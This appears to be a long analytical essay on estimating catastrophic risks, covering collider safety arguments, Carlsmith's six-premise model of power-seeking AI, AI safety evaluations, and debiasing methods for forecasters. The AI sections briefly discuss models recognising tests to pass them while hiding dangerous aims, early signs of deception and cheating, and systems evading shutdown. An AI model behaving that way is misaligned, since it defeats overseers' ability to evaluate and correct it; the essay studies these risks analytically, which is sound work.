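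Some people involved in the decision preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

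That is a good reply, but the formula for flawed arguments creates a problem for Kent's own standard. If even an excellent safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, meeting a limit of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> would require the risk to stay below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> when the argument is flawed. Nobody could justify such a number, so the standard would forbid any experiment if someone had imagined a way it could destroy the world, however far-fetched. Kent admits that research also has some chance of saving many future lives, and a workable rule would have to weigh this against the danger.

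### Inventing the last term

The safety case for RHIC did contain a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Ord and colleagues use this as proof that experts overlook serious errors. They could equally have used it as a warning about the last term in their formula, because the collider was apparently safe even though the argument was flawed. The repaired argument limited the risk to less than one in 10<sup>12</sup> a year, which was lower than the original limit.

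P(X|not A) is the risk if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what it is. The table changes only this number and takes the others from the first example. The last column multiplies the total risk by 6.5 billion people.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
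| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

A frightened reader could pick the first row and a relaxed one the last, and both could say they had used the formula correctly. An apocalyptic or utopian story can easily influence the calculation here, because the number looks technical but isn't based on data.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, where the main fear was of black holes. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. But a higher figure needs an argument too. One way to estimate it is to ask how dangerous the experiment would have seemed before anyone wrote the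 safety report. Most proposed ways of destroying the Earth require several unlikely things to be true, so the probability may be far below 0.15 per cent.

The LHC report was also less vulnerable to error than this calculation suggests, because it contained three arguments, and the second and third each covered some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have left similar ones trapped in the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, the survival of dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter.

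Both colliders have since run for years without incident. That record helps little in choosing a row, because even a risk of 1 in 10,000 would almost certainly have left the Earth intact. The formula is most useful for showing that an estimate of "one in a billion" is overconfident. To replace that estimate with another, a forecaster needs evidence about what would happen if the argument failed.

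### Carlsmith's six premises

Forecasters have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the evidence of asteroid impacts on Earth and the Moon, so they often break the risk into a chain of steps. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. He set out six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

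| Premise | Probability | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power would help it | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
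| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10 per cent.

As in the bioterrorism example, splitting an argument into many steps can make a risk look too small, especially if forecasters hesitate to give any step a very high probability. Carlsmith tested for this by compressing his six premises into three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product is 4.6 per cent, close to his first answer. This is weak reassurance, as he says, because he already knew his original figures when he chose the new ones. A proper test would need different people to estimate the long and short versions.

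Modest changes to the probabilities in the chain also change the result a great deal. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises it from 5 to 12 per cent. When Carlsmith used his own low and high figures, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

The chain also leaves out some routes to disaster. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. He did not count people using obedient AI to seize power or cause a catastrophe. If these omitted dangers had a separate 3 per cent chance, the total risk from AI would be about 8 per cent instead of 5.

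Carlsmith also doubted his conclusion for reasons outside the chain. The conclusion described a very specific future, and he thought such visions usually prove wrong. Most of the people he discussed the subject with had come to it because they were already worried. Both points are close to Hughes's concerns, and Carlsmith deserves credit for raising them against himself. He said he had tried to allow for them, but a reader can't tell how much this changed his conclusion.

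The chain is useful because a reader can revise one part of it at a time as new evidence arrives. A reader at the end of 2026 should put the first premise well above 65 per cent, given AI's recent results in mathematics and its ability to carry out long tasks alone. Many companies now sell AI systems that do such tasks, which supports the second premise. But even if both premises were certain, the total would rise only to 9.9 per cent. Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10 per cent must also reflect a change in at least one other premise, or more weight on the routes he had left out. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can control these systems and correct their failures.

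### What tests of AI measure

Researchers can now measure some things that Carlsmith had to guess. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the latest international review of the evidence, published in February. Besides the gold-medal performance on Mathematical Olympiad questions, the review reports that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier.

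The review's announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), says that AI could complete some programming tasks that take a person several hours. The two statements are compatible, because a system may finish a few long tasks but succeed consistently only on short ones. But a forecaster could cite only the long tasks to sound alarming, or only the short ones to sound reassuring. The announcement also reports that an AI agent finished in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. These results are all from 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

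They are good evidence for Carlsmith's first premise. Getting from them to a catastrophe requires further steps that the tests did not measure.

| Measured | Still an inference |
|---|---|
| An AI agent beat most human teams in a hacking competition | AI could disable defended systems that a society needs, and people could not restore them |
| Some models can tell a test from real use | Models will use this ability to hide dangerous aims |
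| Tests could not rule out that a model would help a novice make a biological weapon | A novice would succeed with the model's help and cause a pandemic |

Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. Like Kent's upper limits, this wording describes what the evidence failed to exclude, and the real help may have been large or negligible. Adding safeguards was still sensible, since proof might not have come until an attack happened.

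A model's ability to recognise a test is a more serious problem for measurement, because it makes good behaviour less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and that a safe model passes a test 95 per cent of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2 per cent. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 9.5 per cent. A laboratory could therefore collect many passes and still learn little about whether its models are dangerous.

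Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the review, told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The article lists early signs of deception and cheating among them. Such findings should raise a reader's estimate of Carlsmith's third premise, which concerns how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways. They are weaker evidence for the fifth, since a model can cheat on a test and still be very far from able to disempower humanity.

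### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, think that estimates of the risk of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy and that they mislead officials. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here. The first is to count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as physicists do with asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of technology and government. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, but forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction by AI at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

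They add that a good record would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. In a hypothetical case, two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, telling which forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

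This is a weakness of ordinary forecasting records, but Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the error undetectable. The number is so large because only one question in a hundred involves a probability below 1 per cent. A test could ask only about rare events. If a forecaster gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, and those forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that none of the events happened. Such a test would expose the habit, but it would not show how good the same person was at judging AI.

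Their political argument is stronger. They hold that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that it must be able to explain its reasons to those who are worse off as a result, which it cannot do by merely citing a figure of "10 per cent". They recommend forecasting nearer and more clearly defined events, such as AI's effects on jobs, and adopting policies that would do some good even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

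One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would increase it. The reader also thought that a policy should do good whether the risk is high or low. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That view is defensible, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

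Another reader raised a problem for both sides. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on what people do until they try to deflect it, so "the risk if nobody acts" has a clear meaning. But companies try to make AI controllable as part of making it useful, and nobody can say what the risk would be without that work. A forecast of AI risk is therefore hard to use unless it states which precautions it assumes.

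Much like Karger, Carlsmith replies to those who would rather do without such numbers that people who try to influence the future are betting on it, even if they never state the odds. Consider a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, and two possible rules that would each cut its probability by a fifth. The first rule costs $20 billion. In purely financial terms, it is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.02/(0.2 × 100), or 0.1 per cent. The second costs $1 trillion, so the risk would have to be above 5 per cent.

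The cheap rule is worth adopting if the risk is anywhere between 1 and 12 per cent, so a government can adopt it without deciding which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of policy. The expensive rule is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5 per cent. If ministers reject it purely on cost, they are acting as though the risk is lower than that, and citizens can reasonably ask them why they think so.

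## Procedures for removing bias from an estimate, and how well they work

A minister who weighs the cost of a rule against a risk depends on whoever estimated the risk. Psychologists, forecasters and risk researchers have proposed several ways for estimators to correct their own biases.

| Procedure | What people do | Main error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-questioning | Check their own reactions for Hughes's four errors | Millennial bias |
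| Defining the event | Name an outcome, a date and a way to check it | Claims too vague to be wrong |
| Considering the opposite | Look for reasons why their first answer is mistaken | Confirmation bias, the habit of seeking support for what one already believes |
| Several reference classes | Start from more than one set of past cases | Picking the comparison that suits the conclusion |
| Independent estimates | Write down a figure before hearing anyone else's | Following the group |
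| Red team | Appoint people to attack the estimate | Flaws that like-minded colleagues overlook |
| Calibration training | Answer many questions and see how often they were right | Overconfidence |

Researchers have tested some of these procedures on quiz questions, business decisions and ordinary political forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast without an outcome and a date, so all the forecasting trials use the second procedure without testing it. But a forecast with a date can still lack a clear basis. Yudkowsky once gave a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 he called this "complete gibberish", because he could no longer say where the numbers had come from.

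### Warning people about their biases

Hughes wants people to ask whether they are ignoring analyses that would undermine their hope or dread, and how political engagement, collective action or a change in state policy could alter the outcome. The second question is more useful because a fatalist has to answer it by naming a policy and explaining why it would fail. Hughes doesn't report any test of whether asking either question reduces bias.

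Simpler warnings against bias have worked poorly in tests. Yudkowsky describes a 1995 experiment in which Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked whether a city had been negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57 per cent called the city negligent. The researchers told a third group about the flood and instructed it to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 per cent still did so.

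Longer training works better. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, randomly assigned people to watch a half-hour video about three biases or to play a computer game for about an hour. The game led players into the same errors, then gave them feedback on how badly they had done and a chance to practise. The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the belief that one is less biased than other people, and the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that others think as one does. The table shows how far bias scores fell from their pre-training level.

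| | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

About 240 people finished the laboratory part of each experiment, and about a fifth of them did not complete the follow-up. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests several times. The random assignment still supports the comparison between the game and the video.

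Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising the biases and telling them apart than people who had played the game, but the players committed fewer of them. Hughes's remedy may have the same limitation as the video, since someone who has read the history of millennial movements could become good at spotting a messianic argument and still make one.

### Considering the opposite

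In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "numbers increasing by two" would try 8-10-12, hear that it fitted and announce that as the rule. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order, and only 21 per cent found it. Trying 1-2-10 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the suspected one.

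*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first of the two games helped with a decision that nobody had connected to it. Business students in Paris played the game either before or after a class exercise based on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after a seal stiffened in the cold. In the exercise, each student acted as the head of a motor-racing team and decided whether to race on a cold day. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed looked inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

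Of the 108 untrained students, 72 per cent made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 59 per cent of the 182 trained ones, a relative reduction of about 19 per cent. Trained students were also less confident in their answers. They had picked their own training sessions and scored slightly higher on a test of reflective thinking. But the difference in choices remained after the researchers allowed for those scores, and it was larger among the 94 students who had played within three days of the exercise, before or after it. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* points out that this is a single field experiment and that other researchers need to repeat it in other settings.

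A sceptic about catastrophic risk may collect failed prophecies, and a campaigner may collect ignored warnings that came true, but neither collection shows how often warnings are right. Reading the other side's case may not correct this bias. In a study by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, students who read an apparently balanced set of arguments about gun control or affirmative action ended up with views further apart than when they began.

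### Training forecasters

Calibration training reduces overconfidence on general-knowledge questions. When Alpert and Raiffa showed people their scores and explained calibration at length, the share of correct answers that fell outside their 98 per cent ranges dropped from 34 to 19 per cent, still far above the 2 per cent expected with good calibration. The order of the questions may also matter. Yudkowsky warns against asking an expert for a best guess before a range, because people start from the guess and adjust too little.

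The best evidence about real forecasts comes from a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit their winning team's accuracy to four things: training, rewards for careful thinking in teams and prediction markets, putting the best forecasters together, and better formulas for combining forecasts. The team assigned people to training at random, and Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, measured the effect of the training alone. It took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. The first-year comparison covered 232 trained forecasters and 152 untrained ones, excluding anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer.

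The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives an event a 61 per cent chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.61)² + (0 − 0.39)², or about 0.30. A 10 per cent improvement lowers this to 0.27, the score for a forecast of 63 per cent. The gain is small, but it takes only an hour's work.

In the final year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who started from reference classes were more accurate, while lessons on political science did not seem to help. The forecasters chose which principles to use, so the better ones may have been more likely to choose reference classes.

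None of this shows that an hour's training would improve an estimate of extinction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions mostly concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 per cent. Brier scores also barely distinguish between forecasts of rare events, even when the forecasts differ tenfold. If nothing happens, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.000002.

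Comparison classes are also hardest to use for catastrophes. Two defensible classes gave estimates of 1 and 33 per cent for the same warning about AI. Writing down both figures stops a forecaster from hiding the choice of class, but does not make that choice easier.

### Estimating alone and arguing afterwards

In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke was let into a room where people were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When three people waited together, someone reported it in 38 per cent of the groups. When a person sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, that person reported it 10 per cent of the time. People look to each other to judge whether there is an emergency, and each person sees that nobody else looks alarmed. Panel members can take their cue from others in the same way if the most senior member speaks first. Having members write down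 their estimates before the discussion preserves worries and doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

The 2022 tournament on existential risk began this way, and its median forecasts were more accurate than the typical individual's. But combining forecasts cannot remove an error that most forecasters share, as when most of those in the tournament underestimated AI.

Panel members should also write down what would change their minds, because people who think they are still weighing the evidence may already have decided. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two jobs how likely they were to take each one. On average, the colleagues gave their favourite a 66 per cent chance, but 23 of the 24 took it.

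A red team is a group assigned to find flaws in a plan or an estimate. Adrian Kent played this role uninvited when he criticised the physicists' safety case for the Brookhaven collider, and they revised it. Yudkowsky thinks such a critic should understand both the technical subject and the psychology of judgement, since a psychologist who cannot read the equations is unlikely to find mistakes in them.

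The 2022 tournament and the smaller AI project that followed it came close to testing red teams on catastrophic risk, since both had people with opposing views examine each other's arguments. Estimates barely changed, but neither project compared panels with and without a red team, and no outcome yet shows whether larger changes would have made the estimates more accurate. There are also no outcomes for testing the other procedures on extinction, so the case for using them there is an extrapolation from easier questions.

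### Separating a claim about paradise and extinction

Suppose someone says at the end of 2026, "Within ten years AI will end disease or end humanity, and only the leading laboratory can decide which." This statement may contain all four of Hughes's errors. "End disease" is utopian because it promises a final state with nothing left to cure, and "end humanity" is apocalyptic. The statement is also fatalist because it allows no third outcome, and messianic because it leaves the whole decision to one laboratory.

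These labels show where the speaker needs evidence, and each part can be rewritten as a question. They do not refute anything, because AI could greatly reduce disease or kill everyone, and one laboratory could matter more than the rest.

| Part of the claim | Question | Evidence for a higher estimate | Evidence for a lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will end disease | Will the world's death rate from disease, adjusted for age, halve by the end of 2036? | Drugs designed with AI pass large trials far more often than other drugs | Promising drugs wait years for trials, factories and clinics |
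| AI will end humanity | Will AI kill at least 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period ending by 2036? | AI systems in ordinary use evade shutdown, and defences against them fail | Outside inspectors keep finding that people can stop and correct highly capable systems |
| One or the other must happen | How much would compulsory outside testing by 2030 reduce the risk of the second event? | Inspectors find dangerous faults, and companies repair them before release | Companies hide faults or move to countries without inspectors |
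| Only the leading laboratory can decide | Will one laboratory be more than a year ahead of every rival at the end of 2030, on tests chosen now? | Its lead grows with each new system | Rivals match its systems within months |

Rewording the questions removed some of the drama but also some of the content. The first question does not cover whether AI caused the improvement. Finding that out would require comparing diseases that have new AI-designed treatments with diseases that do not. The second replaces extinction with a catastrophe that some people would survive to record, so its answer is only an upper limit on the chance of extinction by that route. The third can never be fully settled, because the world will either have compulsory testing or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise.

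The estimators then consider the opposite. Those who are hopeful about medicine consider that a drug discovered in 2034 may still be in trials at the deadline. Those who think catastrophe is impossible within ten years ask how many of their reasons depend on AI improving slowly. Next, they look at reference classes. People have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox, which suggests a very low estimate for the first question. But vaccines and antibiotics quickly cut deaths from some infections, which suggests a higher one.

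Five panel members now write down their estimates without consulting each other. These figures are invented:

- Halving the death rate from disease: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 30 per cent, with a median of 5.
- A catastrophe caused by AI: 0.1, 0.5, 2, 5 and 20 per cent, with a median of 2.

If the two events cannot both happen, these medians imply a 93 per cent chance of neither, an outcome the original claim excluded. A red team should then ask which outcomes make up that 93 per cent. They might include people losing control of their governments to AI without mass deaths, which would need a separate question.

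The panel should also agree in advance how much a piece of evidence would count. Suppose its members put the chance that deaths from disease will halve at 5 per cent, and agree that the success rate in large drug trials would be three times as likely to double if deaths were going to halve as if they were not. A doubling would then raise their estimate to about 14 per cent (odds of 15 to 95, up from 5 to 95). A member who stayed at 5 per cent would have to explain what was wrong with the agreed figure. Calibration training comes last, and is useful here mostly as a record of members' past accuracy. Members who were overconfident on earlier questions have a reason to widen their ranges on these.

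### Separating a dismissal

The opposite claim, "Doom talk is just religion, so the risk is zero", is equally flawed. It commits the genetic fallacy by judging the risk from where warnings come from or how they sound. An apocalyptic sound alone should rarely lower the estimate by much.

Saying that the risk is zero is Hughes's optimistic error, even if the speaker doesn't believe in a coming paradise. It leads to the same inaction as fatalism, because no precaution can reduce a risk that is already zero. The speaker may also mock someone else as a messiah, but does not claim to be one.

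No evidence can change a probability of exactly zero, because multiplying odds of 0 to 1 by any likelihood ratio leaves them at 0 to 1. Someone who really meant zero would have to keep that estimate even while an AI catastrophe was under way. Most people who say zero probably mean that the risk is too small to bother with, which they can express as a small probability above zero.

Suppose the speaker settles on 0.1 per cent for the second question in the table, and an alarmed colleague settles on 20 per cent. Both think AI systems are ten times as likely to begin evading shutdown in ordinary use in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. If this happens, the speaker should go up to about 1 per cent and the colleague to about 71 per cent. They would still disagree, but the same evidence would have raised both estimates.

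The sceptic should also use more than one reference class, including both failed prophecies and scientists' dismissals of new dangers. For example, when Leo Szilard suggested that a nuclear chain reaction could be used to make a bomb, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!", because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate. A red team would then ask the sceptic which engineering facts support an estimate of 0.1 per cent and not 1 per cent, since religious history is no help in choosing between the two.

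### Using biases against opponents

Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make a person's judgement worse. Taber and Lodge found that politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning, because they could raise more objections to arguments they disliked. A reader who learns about overconfidence can dismiss any confident opponent as overconfident, and will change her own mind more slowly. Yudkowsky therefore avoids discussing calibration research with people until he has told them about confirmation bias.

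He thinks some accusations are harder to abuse than others. A critic who accuses someone of the conjunction fallacy will naturally list the details that make the story less likely, and other people can check the list. With Hughes's labels, a critic can call a laboratory's supporters messianic without offering anything to check. Requiring the critic to supply a question, such as whether rivals are more than a year behind, would make the labels much less tempting to abuse.

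Some of the training results are more encouraging than Yudkowsky's warning. The first game reduced people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others, and the trained students in Paris also showed less of this tendency than the untrained ones. Teaching people about bias therefore need not make them smug. But these results came from questionnaires about bias in general, while Taber and Lodge chose subjects on which students already had strong opinions, such as gun control. Arguments about the end of the world are probably more like those subjects.

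### When a whole field shares the same values

Training individuals would do little to remove a bias in what a field has agreed to measure. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk has such a bias. They criticise a "techno-utopian approach" that combines the beliefs that people should use technology to become more than human, that the best future has the greatest total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh the needs of people alive now.

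These values affect how the risk is defined. Bostrom has defined an existential catastrophe to include a permanent failure to reach a very advanced level of technology. Cremer and Kemp point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technical progress would then count as a catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Suppose extinction has a 2 per cent chance and permanent stagnation a further 10 per cent. A researcher who counts both reports an existential risk of 12 per cent, while one who counts only extinction reports 2 per cent, and neither has made an error that calibration training could correct. Journalists have repeatedly reported Toby Ord's one in six chance of an existential catastrophe as a one in six chance of extinction.

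Cremer and Kemp also think the field is too uniform. It is concentrated in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, and technology billionaires provide much of its money. They suspect its members favour speculative dangers such as AI, for which they can tell a complete story of extinction, over better-documented ones such as climate change. They also accuse the field of assuming that nobody can stop a technology, which is the fatalism Hughes describes, but across a whole profession. Their counterexample is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, but a 1976 treaty banned the military use of such techniques and seems to have curtailed further research.

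They propose four remedies:

- Study the probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.
- State the moral and factual assumptions behind every estimate.
- Borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine how exposed and vulnerable people are, how one failure leads to another, and what harm the response might do.
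- Bring in people with different beliefs and backgrounds, and put policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies and the wider public.

The first two would have prevented the confusion between 2 and 12 per cent, and they take almost no effort. Cremer and Kemp defend the fourth against the objection that scholars only explore ideas and do not need a mandate from voters. They answer that the field seeks influence and has it, since its ideas have reached a report by the UN Secretary-General and advisers to the British government.

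They also argue that diversity makes groups more accurate. They cite mathematical work and simulations by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers did better than a less diverse group whose members were individually more accurate. The argument is less convincing for small probabilities. Diversity helps when people make different mistakes that partly cancel out, but members of the public share a difficulty with very small numbers, which showed when researchers asked them for odds. Adding engineers, epidemiologists and historians to a panel is therefore more likely to improve the estimate than adding people at random. Citizens have a much stronger claim to decide which risks are worth taking than to estimate them, because they will bear the consequences.

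The 2022 tournament gives some evidence on whether the field's membership biases its estimates. The experts had closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters and gave higher estimates of extinction, as Cremer and Kemp would predict. But the experts also predicted AI's progress more accurately, so the field's membership may have brought knowledge as well as bias. A field's social make-up is a reason to get a second estimate from outside it, though the outside estimate may not be better.

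### Keeping the motive out of the number

Hughes values fear and hope because they can push slow institutions into acting, but Cremer and Kemp warn that frightened governments often take emergency powers and keep them. One study they cite found that countries whose leaders had more emergency powers suffered more deaths in natural disasters, after allowing for the size of the disaster. The study is observational, and countries with such powers may differ in other ways, but it counts against assuming that alarm leads to useful action.

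People can stay strongly motivated to prevent a disaster without raising their estimate of its probability if they place a higher value on what would be lost. The $20 billion rule in the earlier example was worth its cost at any risk above 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks the loss would be ten times as bad should support the rule at any risk above 0.01 per cent, without having to persuade herself or anyone else that the disaster is likely.

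Doctors may sometimes fail to separate how likely a disease is from how bad it would be to miss it. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead collected physicians' estimates for 1,531 patients who had come in with a cough. Where the physicians were most confident of pneumonia, they gave it an average probability of 88 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent of those patients had it. Overconfidence could explain this, but some physicians may also have raised their estimates because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A physician who thinks the chance is 20 per cent can say so and still order the X-ray.

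A panel can make the separation easier by fixing its probabilities before it discusses what to do, and by leaving the decision to other people. The rule for acting on the estimate also matters. Yudkowsky fears that if merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to stop a project, no scientist would ever suggest one again, and he admits that he has no solution. A graduated rule might reduce the problem. If a small estimate led only to an outside review, and officials banned a project only when the review upheld the risk, a physicist worried about a one-in-a-million risk would have less reason to keep quiet.
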